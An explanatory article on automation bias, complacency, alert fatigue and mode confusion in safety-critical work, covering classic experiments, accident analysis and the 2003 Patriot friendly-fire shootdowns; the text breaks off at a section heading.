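# Human-automation interaction problems in organisations: organisational causes and remedies in safety-critical work

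## What goes wrong when people work with automated tools

Human-automation interaction is the study of how people work with machines that do part of a job for them, such as autopilots, alarm systems, software that scores patients or suspects, and AI programs that carry out whole tasks. In this field, an automated decision tool is a system that classifies, scores, recommends or acts, and whose output a person is supposed to use, check or stop. People who work with these tools sometimes trust them too much, sometimes ignore them, and sometimes lose the ability to do the job without them. Which of these problems occurs depends a good deal on what managers, buyers and designers decided months or years earlier.

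### A tool that is right 98 times in 100

In an invented case, a gas company has one controller on each night shift, who watches pressure readings from a long network of pipes. The company uses a tool that sorts unusual pressure patterns into "leak" and "normal" and is right 98 times in 100. The controller has human oversight of the tool, which means they can check its output and correct it, or stop the tool. The work is safety-critical because an error can kill or seriously injure someone.

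In a month the tool sorts 5,000 patterns, and 50 of them come from real leaks. If it is equally accurate on leaks and on harmless patterns, it catches 49 leaks and misses one. It also raises 99 false alarms, because 2 per cent of the 4,950 harmless patterns is 99. So two alerts in three are false, although the tool is exactly as accurate as the vendor promised. (A tool that labelled every pattern "normal" would be right 99 times in 100, and useless.)

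On a busy Friday, the controller has two repair crews on the phone and has stopped opening the pressure traces behind the tool's "normal" labels. If she checks less often than the tool's real reliability warrants, she is showing automation complacency. One of those traces shows the only leak the tool missed that month, and she makes an omission error by missing it too because nothing flagged it. An hour later, the tool marks a leak on the line to a hospital. She closes the valve, although a crew at the spot has just reported normal pressure. Acting on the tool's wrong advice is a commission error. Both errors come from automation bias, the tendency to follow a tool's output in place of other available evidence.

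Alert fatigue is a declining response to alerts after many that were false or unimportant, as when an operator starts clearing them unread. Disuse is ignoring or switching off a tool that would have helped, as when an operator mutes it altogether. Skill decay is the loss of a skill that a tool has made less necessary. An operator who read traces herself every night three years ago may be slow and unsure when the tool goes down and she has to read them again. Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which setting a tool is in. For example, an operator may wait for a tool to close a valve automatically when it is set only to give advice.

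If the controller had believed the crew and left the hospital's valve open, she would have made an override, which is a decision that departs from the tool's output. Appropriate reliance means following the tool when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Telling her to trust the tool more, or to trust it less, does not achieve this, because on this one shift she trusted it too much at some points and too little at others.

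The tool may still have been a good purchase. Suppose controllers working alone used to find 42 of the 50 leaks. The company now finds 49, and fewer people are in danger. But the better average doesn't show that the failures have gone away. The controller misses the remaining leak because she is no longer looking, and she is out of practice when the tool has an outage. Lecture material from NASA states the trade-off as a general rule that more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. Researchers dispute whether that rule carries over from experiments to complex workplaces. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, answers critics who doubt it ("DOA" is the degree of automation).

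### From doing the work to watching it

The controller used to read traces but now watches a program read them. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why this change is harder on people than it looks. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks.

Her argument begins with the designer, who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, usually including taking over when the automation fails. Often nobody has thought much about how to support the person doing these tasks.

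Operators need practised manual skills to take over from an automated system. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. Operators usually take over because something is wrong with the plant, and they then need more skill and a lighter workload than average.

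Knowledge also fades without use. People most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They mostly don't retain classroom theory without practice. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire. Operators also need a current picture of what the plant is doing. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. An operator who takes over because of an alarm has no time to do this and acts on very little information.

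Bainbridge argued that operators cannot simply watch more carefully. Citing vigilance studies from around 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm is therefore needed, and somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Good automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control.

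The most fundamental difficulty is that people cannot check a computer's decisions as they happen if it was installed because it decides faster and on more information than they can. Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task", since the operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable and has no clear basis for doing so.

Her five-page paper presents an argument rather than an experiment. She granted that frequent alarms keep a plant's operators in practice, so the problem grows as systems become more reliable. The most successful systems, which rarely need operators to step in, may need the most spending on training, so a low failure rate is a poor reason to cut the training budget.

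Recent papers apply the argument to AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Bainbridge's operators had at least once known how to run the plant, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that some users may never build the skills. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points to workers who use agents to work outside their own field.

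### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is the operator's voluntary act of switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting it. Abuse occurs when designers automate functions, and managers introduce the automation, without due regard for its effect on human performance, which makes the operator's job a by-product of the machine.

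*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, and the mills lost much of the benefit. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

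A job of pure monitoring is boring but very responsible, and it gives operators no chance to keep up the skill that the responsibility demands. Whatever their reasons, the night-shift operators who switched to manual control were practising that skill.

Parasuraman and Riley also claimed that abuse promotes both misuse and disuse. For example, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often arise because whoever set the alarm threshold did not consider how rare the dangerous event is. In the gas company, leaks make up one pattern in a hundred, so a tool with 98 per cent accuracy produces two false alerts for every true one. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more leaks, and the controller is seldom the one who chooses between them.

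### Where the terms blur

Writers differ on how to separate complacency from automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), count reduced vigilance as part of automation bias. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats the two as overlapping and gives attention a central role in both. The distinction is still useful because complacency concerns how often a person checks the system, while bias concerns how the person responds to evidence that contradicts it.

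Complacency is also hard to establish after an accident, though people allege it easily. A controller who checks one in fifty outputs from a very reliable tool may be checking at a sensible rate and have missed the error through bad luck. Before calling her complacent, an investigator needs to know how reliable the tool was and what else she had to do at the time.

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that automation bias persists with new AI tools, including those used for medical diagnosis.

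Alert fatigue is hard to measure. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, cites a hospital whose monitors produced more than 2 million alerts in one month from 66 intensive-care beds. Most alerts in health care have no clinical consequence, so clinicians ought to ignore most of them, and a high rate of ignored alerts does not by itself show fatigue. The danger is that clinicians come to ignore the critical alerts too. Of the 22 systematic reviews examined in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring a significant, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. A hospital cannot do this if it recorded no baseline when it switched the alerts on.

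Unlike the other problems, mode confusion can affect people who are attentive and suitably sceptical. A mode is a state of the system that determines what a given control does. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) compares the problem to pressing the power button on a universal remote to turn on the DVD player, but turning off the television because the remote is in television mode. Cockpits don't have room for a separate control for every function, so many controls do several jobs, and "What's it doing now?" has become a common question among pilots.

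### Errors at the console and decisions upstream

After an accident, people look first at the last person who touched the controls. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, called this the person approach. He acknowledged that blaming an individual is satisfying and legally convenient, and that it suits managers. But he objected that mishaps fall into recurrent patterns, with the same circumstances provoking similar errors in different people. Replacing the person therefore does not change the circumstances that provoke the errors.

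James Reason pictured an organisation's defences as layers. Some are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, and others consist of people or procedures. Every layer has weaknesses, like the holes in a slice of Swiss cheese, but these holes open, close and shift. A hole in one layer usually does no harm. An accident happens when holes in many layers line up for a moment and let a hazard through.

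The holes come from active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, such as the controller closing the hospital's valve. Their effects are direct and usually short-lived. Latent conditions come from decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and top management. Some, such as understaffing, time pressure, fatigue and inexperience, provoke errors in the workplace. Others, such as untrustworthy alarms and unworkable procedures, weaken the defences for years. A latent condition can lie dormant for a long time, and the decision that created it was not necessarily a mistake.

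With hindsight, an investigator can describe almost any past decision as a latent condition, since every organisation is short of something. The label is justified when the condition existed before the accident, someone could have known about it, and there is a plausible path from it to the error. Used this way, it is close to what this field calls an organisational precursor, which is a condition set by the organisation before an incident that makes a human-automation failure more likely. Reason's practical argument for looking at latent conditions was that people can find and repair them before anything happens, whereas the exact form of the next active failure is hard to foresee. Much of the repair consists of organisational routines, which are repeated practices, such as drills, reviews and staffing rules, that do not depend on one person's initiative.

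Kahn and colleagues divide the causes of automation bias into three levels: the user, the technical design and the organisation. User causes are knowledge, experience and trust. Design causes are the interface and the feedback it gives. Organisational causes are formal guidance, procurement rules, audits, incentives, stated priorities, training expectations and informal norms. Kahn and colleagues treat workload and time pressure as a further layer, outside the scope of their study.

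The levels overlap. A user's knowledge depends on the training the employer paid for, and workload depends on how many people the employer put on the shift. Sometimes the organisation is the biased user. The UK Post Office relied on a faulty accounting system, and 736 sub-postmasters were wrongfully prosecuted. The Post Office found it easier to believe that hundreds of postmasters were stealing than that the software was faulty, despite substantial evidence of the fault.

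### Conditions to look for

Eight kinds of organisational precursor are worth looking for in any failure of this sort.

- Staffing: how many people watch the system, how experienced they are, and whether their number fell when the tool arrived. The gas company might have paid for its tool by removing the second night controller.
- Training, above all practice for the hour when the tool is down or wrong. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or a simulator if that was out of the question.
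- Default settings decide which mode the system starts in, where the alert threshold sits and what happens if nobody acts. On a busy shift few people change them. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, participants corrected wrong AI suggestions less often when correcting took extra effort.
- Workload, because complacency appears when other tasks compete for the same person's attention.
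- Purchasing and local testing. A vendor's 98 per cent may come from different pipes, with a different share of real leaks, and only a trial on the buyer's own network will show the difference.
- Incentives, which also act on suppliers. PSNet notes that developers of hospital software have been reluctant to remove useless alerts, for fear of liability if a patient came to harm without a warning.
- Feedback: whether the controller learns the next day which labels were wrong, and whether managers see missed leaks or only the number of alerts cleared.
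- Lines of responsibility. An operator has to know which tasks the computer is handling and how, Bainbridge wrote, or the same problems arise as in a human team with no clear division of duties. Someone also needs the authority to switch the tool off at two in the morning without first finding a manager.

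## How these problems are studied, and what laboratory experiments have found

Managers at the gas company may suspect that removing the second night controller made missed leaks more likely. They could look for evidence in accident reports, the company's records, interviews with controllers or published experiments. Evidence from these sources often conflicts, mostly because each source omits something that another includes.

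### Accident reports and the shifts nobody investigates

An accident investigation reconstructs one event in detail and covers more of the path from a management decision to an injury than any other method. Investigators can trace a missed warning back through the shift roster, the training budget and the purchase contract. The people they study were doing real work with real consequences.

But investigators know the outcome, which makes them prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was for the people involved. When the controller closed the hospital's valve, she had an alert that conflicted with what a repair crew was telling her. Afterwards it is obvious which was right. Reiman and Rollenhagen, who write about bias in safety management, discuss hindsight bias together with attribution error, the habit of explaining what people did by their character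 while overlooking their circumstances. They think these biases partly explain why mistaken theories of safety have sometimes survived even major accidents, because people explain the accident in a way that fits the theory they already had.

An investigator's theory also limits what they can find. Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, objects to models that describe operators and organisations as mechanisms with working and failing parts. He argues that these models are poorly suited to what he calls drift into failure, a gradual slide towards an accident in an otherwise very safe system. If the gas company's controllers check traces slightly less often each year, and nothing happens, there may be no broken part to identify.

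Accident reports also do not show how often operators behave the same way when nothing goes wrong. Suppose that in eight of ten accidents with some tool, the operator had not checked its output. If operators also skip the check on 80 per cent of uneventful shifts, skipping it does not distinguish the shifts that end badly. If they skip it on only 20 per cent of uneventful shifts, the same eight accidents are strong evidence that skipping the check is linked to accidents. Readers cannot tell which is the case from the reports alone, because nobody investigates uneventful shifts. The reports also leave out the shifts on which somebody caught the tool's mistake.

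### Logs, observation and interviews

Override records also cover uneventful shifts. A company can use a year of logs to work out how often staff departed from the tool's output, at what hours and under what workload, without a researcher present whose observation could affect their behaviour. But logs seldom record the reason for an override. A log may show that a controller dismissed an alert at 2:14 in the morning without showing whether she had looked at the trace first.

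Someone also has to establish who was right, which can be difficult after a successful intervention. If a controller acts on an early warning and prevents a burst pipe, the record may look the same as that of a false alarm.

Observing people at work reveals things that logs would not contain. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, describe an observational study by Cook and Woods of anaesthetic teams given new equipment for monitoring patients during heart bypass operations. The equipment did not show rapid changes in blood pressure in a usable way, so before each operation technicians plugged in the cables, labelled the channels, zeroed the sensors, assigned the channels to a particular window and opened that window. The teams came to call the result the "normal" screen, although technicians had to rebuild it each time.

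Hollnagel and Dekker use the case to illustrate the difference between work as imagined, which is how designers and managers think a job goes, and work as done. They argue that people fill the gap between the two by varying what they do, and that departing from a procedure can be safer than following it when the situation is unusual. A manager who treats every override as a violation would miss this. One weakness of observation is that an observer sees a few teams for a limited time, and may never see the rare failure being studied.

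Interviews can supply the reasons for people's actions, which logs don't record. But interviews rely on memory, and people often don't know why they did something.

### Experiments with planted errors

To find out whether a condition causes errors, researchers have to vary that condition and hold the rest steady. In a laboratory experiment, they build a simulated task, decide in advance when the automated tool will fail, and randomly assign people to different versions. Because they know the right answer to every case, they can count every error. In a related design, professionals judge test cases from their own field, some of which come with wrong advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used this design with 28 pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions*.

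In both designs, no one is harmed if a student misses a gauge, and a participant who wants to go home has little reason to check carefully. This probably makes people look more careless than they would be at work.

The error rates are also artificial, which may bias the results in the opposite direction. A tool that failed once in five years would be useless in a one-hour experiment, so researchers make it fail several times. Participants who have just seen a failure tend to start checking again, but controllers who have gone five years without one have no such reminder. Percentages from the laboratory therefore shouldn't be applied directly to a control room. Comparisons between two groups that did the same artificial task are more trustworthy, because both groups had the same stakes and saw the same failures.

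### Why a high agreement rate proves nothing

Suppose three controllers, Ruth, Omar and Jean, take a test on 200 old pressure patterns, each of which an engineer has confirmed as a leak or normal. Each controller labels a pattern "leak" or "normal" without help, sees the tool's label, and then gives a final answer. The tool is right on 180 patterns and wrong on 20.

To keep the arithmetic simple, all three start with the same 165 right answers. On the 180 patterns where the tool is right, they start with 150 right answers and 30 wrong ones. On the 20 where it is wrong, they start with 15 right and 5 wrong. They never change an answer that the tool agrees with, so only the other 45 patterns can be used to measure reliance. On 30 of these, the advice could correct a mistake, and on 15 it could lead them to change a right answer to a wrong one.

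| | Ruth | Omar | Jean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected after right advice (out of 30) | 18 | 24 | 30 |
| Right answers given up after wrong advice (out of 15) | 15 | 9 | 3 |
| Final answers that agree with the tool (out of 200) | 188 | 188 | 188 |
| Final answers that are right (out of 200) | 168 | 180 | 192 |

All three agree with the tool 94 per cent of the time, but Jean gets 192 answers right, more than she or the tool could get alone. Omar gets 180, the same as the tool alone. Ruth gets 168, because the tool is right all 12 times she rejects its advice.

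A manager who sees only the agreement rate cannot tell how much controllers rely on the tool. In 155 of the 188 agreements, the controller gave the same answer as the tool before seeing the tool's, so those cases are not evidence of reliance. A controller who was always right would agree with this tool exactly 90 per cent of the time, so a rising agreement rate could easily mean that controllers are accepting more of its errors.

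Researchers often measure automation bias by counting the right answers that people give up after wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues take this measure from a 2012 systematic review by Goddard and colleagues, and report that studies in several branches of medicine have found rates of 6 to 11 per cent. Their own study found a rate of about 7 per cent. Readers need to know the denominator to compare such percentages. Omar's nine switches from a right answer to a wrong one are 4.5 per cent of all his cases, 45 per cent of the cases in which the tool was wrong, and 60 per cent of the cases in which the tool was wrong and his first answer was right.

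Some tools give a number instead of a label. Researchers then often calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moved towards the advice as a share of how far they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a controller estimates a leak at 40 litres a minute, the tool estimates 60 and she settles on 50, the weight is her shift of 10 divided by the gap of 20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the tool, and 1 means she adopted its number. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30 per cent of the way towards the advice on average, and they give 50 per cent as a generally rational use of independent, well-meant advice. Advice deserves more weight if it comes from a much better judge than the user, and less if it comes from a worse one. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals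 the advice, because the formula then divides by zero.

All of this requires people to answer first without the tool. Giving that answer may change what they do next, since they may defend an answer they have committed to, and some organisations ask for a first answer for exactly that reason. Rosbach and colleagues had their experts judge the images alone, then again with AI advice two weeks later. The gap makes the experts less likely to remember their first answers, but some would have changed some answers in that time even without the advice.

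### Steady automation and busy operators

This field's founding experiments are more than 15 years old, and most used students and desktop computers. They are still worth knowing in detail because several of them varied conditions that an organisation controls.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people steer a simulated flight by hand, manage its fuel and monitor an automated system meant to detect malfunctions. Each person did four 30-minute sessions. The share of malfunctions that the automation caught stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

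After about 20 minutes, people using automation of constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing what it had missed. That reliability was low in some cases, so a poor tool does not necessarily keep its users alert. People seem to stop looking when the automation performs the same way for long enough.

Alternating reliability is hardly a remedy, because organisations wouldn't buy a tool that becomes less reliable every ten minutes. A more useful finding for managers is that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the reliability varied. The controller with two repair crews on the phone had other tasks as well, which was the condition that produced the misses. But the results don't show that the company should have someone do nothing but watch a screen all night, because the sessions lasted half an hour, about as long as Bainbridge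 thought anyone could keep up effective visual attention.

### Better on average, worse when the tool is silent

The 1993 experiment compared different kinds of automation. To find out how automation itself affects people's attention, researchers needed a group that worked without it. In 1999, Skitka and two colleagues published an experiment that included such a group. She describes it in *Automation*, her final report on a research agreement with NASA.

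Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights, each lasting just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and had to press the right button when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on a map. There were 100 such events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. It failed to announce six events, and on six others it gave an instruction that conflicted with the gauges or the map. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

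Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65 per cent, but 2.44 misses out of six is 59 per cent.) Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one followed none, and 23 per cent followed all six.

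The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. Whether this was an improvement depends on which events they missed, since five more correct answers about routine map points would not make up for two missed fires. The aid itself was right on 88 of the 100 events, almost exactly the aided students' score. Omar's result on the pressure patterns was similar.

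The students underrated the aid. It announced 94 per cent of the events, but their average estimate was about 81 per cent. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Telling staff that a tool is imperfect is therefore not enough if the way the job is set up gives them the impression that the tool has taken over the watching.

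The experiment was artificial in that the gauges were always right, so anyone who followed the aid when it contradicted them was clearly wrong. At work, the other evidence can also be wrong, as when repair crews misread meters. A controller who trusts a good tool over a doubtful reading may therefore be acting sensibly.

### Adding a person, an order or a warning

An organisation that learns of such errors will probably first consider adding a second person or telling staff to check the aid's instructions. Skitka's report describes an experiment that tested both. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in pairs. The researchers told some students that they could check the aid's instructions and others that they must. They explained to another group what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" next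 to each instruction from the aid.

Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and nothing the researchers tried changed this significantly. They followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. The explanation reduced this number, but the second person, the order to check and the word on the screen did not. Students who received the explanation followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training and 3.31 after the order to check. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the same conclusions in 2000.

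The "co-pilots" in these crews shared responsibility for monitoring, but they also had to work through a sheet of 75 multiplication problems, and only the pilot pressed the buttons. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a colleague whose whole job is to check. It is a fair model of a control room where the second person has other work, which is how many organisations would use a second operator.

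In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Strictly, these results fit that conclusion, because students who had been taught about commission errors still made many. But the explanation cut those errors by about a third compared with ordinary training, which a training manager who read only the review's summary would not expect.

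Results on accountability are mixed. In another student experiment from 2000, Skitka and her colleagues found less automation bias when they held people accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a simulator and found no significant effect of imposed accountability, possibly because pilots already feel accountable enough that an experimenter's instruction adds nothing. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more, but this result came from a post hoc analysis, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

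### Letting trainees see the tool fail

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether letting people experience an aid's failures works better than only telling them about failures. In the experiment, 24 engineering students looked after the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. An aid raised the alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. During training, all the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid worked perfectly on all ten practice faults for half of the students, but for the others it missed two without raising an alarm, and the experimenter made sure they knew.

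The test that followed lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly and then missed the tenth. Eighty per cent of the students who had only heard a warning also missed it, compared with 18 per cent of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. The students who had seen those misses also checked the system's readings more often when there was no fault, about 19 times a minute compared with 14.

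The difference had almost gone when the aid missed another fault a little later. This time, 22 per cent of the warned group and 18 per cent of the trained group also missed it. The warned group had learned about as much from one real failure as they would have from the training, but in a control room that first failure could kill somebody.

The training did not help students with the last fault in the test, which came with a wrong diagnosis. Altogether, 74 per cent ordered the wrong repair, in roughly equal numbers from each group. They had learned that the alarm could stay silent but had not concluded that the diagnosis could be wrong. Conversely, in an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, trainees who met false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system any more closely while the aid was quiet. Drills in which the tool stops working may therefore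 do little to prepare staff for a tool that is running but gives wrong information.

Each percentage is based on a group of only about ten people, but the difference at the first missed fault is large enough to take seriously. The students took the test on the same day as the training, so the results don't show how long the lesson lasts.

There are fewer recent tests of remedies than one might expect. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* says that earlier attempts had limited or mixed success, and describes a 2023 experiment in which 93 people judged job applicants using a dashboard that gave each applicant a suitability score. Participants had to open more detailed screens to verify the score. Those who had heard about possible system errors checked more, but a reminder that they were responsible for the decision did not have that effect, much as with the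 pilots. The pattern therefore appeared again in a very different task, though hiring is not safety-critical work.

Researchers also still use the older kind of laboratory task. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) reports an experiment on how the direction of an aid's errors affects people's trust and reliance when they try to keep simulated drones from colliding.

### Does "complacency" explain anything?

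Some researchers think that "complacency", the field's central term, is part of the problem because it can make explanations circular. For example, an investigator might say that a controller failed to check because she was complacent, then cite her failure to check as evidence of complacency.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) made this objection in *Human factors and folk models*, using complacency as their main example. They argued that the term replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into smaller, measurable parts. They also argued that no observation could disprove explanations based on it, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant for. They wanted researchers to focus less on inferring states of mind and more on describing what people do.

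Examples of the word "complacency" being stretched are easy to find. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, a consultancy's page on how safety investigations use the word, lists a police helicopter crew who passed up chances to land in worsening weather, a pilot who miscalculated a take-off at his home base, and an inquiry that found a whole organisation's approach to parachuting complacent. Some reports use the term without defining it. One remedy seems unlikely to suit all these cases.

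Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, mainly defending three related concepts that critics had also called folk concepts: trust, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them). They cited a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, bodily signals and questionnaires, and can distinguish them from how well a person performs, so a claim about trust, for example, can be shown to be false.

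The spacecraft experiment suggests how complacency could meet the same standard. Bahner and colleagues listed in advance the readings a student would need to verify each diagnosis, then recorded what share of them the student opened. This measures checking regardless of whether anything went wrong. It also had some predictive value. Students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89 per cent of the relevant readings on the earlier faults, compared with 49 per cent for those who missed it.

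The measure also identified cases that complacency cannot explain. A fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair followed the aid even though they had opened every reading they needed to see that its advice was wrong. They may have looked at the numbers without taking them in, or trusted the aid over their own understanding. In either case, requiring staff to open the evidence would not have prevented the error.

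Accident investigators seldom have a record like this, so Dekker and Hollnagel's objection mostly holds for accident reports. When investigators do have one, it would be more informative to write that the operator opened two of the nine relevant readings.

### Students, crowd workers and professionals

A systematic review gathers the studies on a question by a stated method and can show whether a finding recurs with other people and other tools. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a review that pools the numbers from several studies, which found that wrong advice from a clinical tool made a wrong judgement 26 per cent more likely. This increase is relative, so if clinicians working alone get 20 in 100 such cases wrong, they would get about 25 wrong with the bad advice.

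However, a review can't correct flaws in the studies it combines. If most experiments test people who don't care about the task, the average result mostly describes such people.

Differences in participants and tasks may explain why experiments on AI tools disagree about automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, examined why results conflict in experiments on AI systems that give reasons for their recommendations. They count nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Of the studies that found it, five gave crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, problems such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two gave people with professional knowledge tasks unlike their own work. Three gave professionals realistic tasks and found much weaker automation bias. (These add up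 to ten, although the survey's total is nine.) All four studies that found no automation bias also used professionals on tasks that fitted their jobs.

This is also a reason to be careful with the founding experiments, since most of their participants were students. But professionals are not necessarily safe, since Parasuraman and Manzey's review found both complacency and automation bias among experts, and simple practice did not remove the complacency. A study with a handful of specialists can also easily miss a moderate effect, and counting studies for and against ignores how large each study was.

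The survey also cannot show which difference between the studies matters, because several occur together. Professionals in realistic studies know more than crowd workers, care more about the answer and face a task that makes sense to them. Many of the studies that found automation bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging something they can verify.

Ziadeh and Knoche think that motivation explains a good part of the difference. Crowd workers earn more by finishing quickly and have no stake in the decision. If that is right, professional status is weak protection, because an employer can take the motivation away. A company that rates its staff by how many cases they clear, and never tells them which ones they got wrong, gives them much the same reasons to accept whatever the tool recommends.

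## Air defence crews: Patriot in 2003 and Aegis in 1988 and 2024

Air defence crews using two highly automated American systems, the Army's land-based Patriot and the Navy's ship-based Aegis, have shot down friendly and civilian aircraft. Indifference is unlikely to explain much of this, because these crews have far more at stake than crowd workers do. A crew that lets a missile through may die, and a crew that fires at the wrong target may kill its own side's pilots or a plane full of passengers.

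### Authorising a shot and stopping one

Patriot and Aegis both use radar to detect objects in the air, and show each one to the crew as a track, a symbol that moves across the screen. The crew or the system then labels the track as a friend, an enemy or unknown. The evidence includes the object's position, speed and electronic emissions, and its response to Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a query that the aircraft's transponder should answer with the right code. A missing reply is only weak evidence of an enemy, because a friendly aircraft also fails to reply if the equipment at either end is broken.

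In their comparison of the two systems, Kahn and colleagues list settings that match closely.

| Aegis setting | Patriot setting | What the crew has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Manual identification | Label each track |
| Identification doctrine | Automatic identification | Check the labels that the system assigns |
| Auto SM | Semi-automatic engagement | Authorise fire, or nothing happens |
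| Auto-Special | Automatic engagement | Stop the system, or it fires |

If a distracted or doubtful crew does nothing, the system will not fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it will fire at every track that meets the preset criteria. A Patriot operator can still abort a missile in flight.

An automatic mode is useful because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through each step, and a large salvo would overwhelm a crew that had to approve every shot. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot, on and off, for more than 35 years, accepts this in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He warns that a crew facing such a salvo can also trust the system too little and restrain it. He criticises the Army for using automatic mode without preparing its crews for it, and in airspace where the system was likely to misidentify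 objects.

### Two shootdowns in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Hawley counts both shootdowns among Patriot's 11 ballistic missile engagements in the war, although the system had not classified the Tornado as a ballistic missile.

Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as its own. The rules at the time allowed a unit to fire at such a missile in self-defence. The unit made a commission error by firing, but it did not break the rules.

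Commanders then wanted another check before any further shot, so they had the units put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Anyone who did so was therefore giving permission to fire, whether or not they realised it.

The second shootdown happened under this arrangement. Electromagnetic interference had produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered the batteries below, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted them to be prepared, but either didn't know or forgot in the rush that they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor turned on its seeker to find the ballistic missile, but there was no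 missile and the seeker found the F-18 instead.

This was mode confusion across two levels of command. The same order would have had the effect the director intended if the batteries had been in semi-automatic mode.

An Army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the director because it found there had been enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and the finding an obvious case of hindsight bias. He believed the crews had done what the Army trained them to do, and he doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an F-18.

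Published accounts leave some doubt about which mode Patriot was in during each incident. Hawley describes the F-18 engagement as automatic, and his wording suggests that the unit that shot down the Tornado was also in automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track. If so, requiring a person to authorise fire did not protect those aircraft. People can reject a bad recommendation only if they have time to examine it and know enough to doubt it. Hawley similarly writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

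### From a forbidden mode to the default

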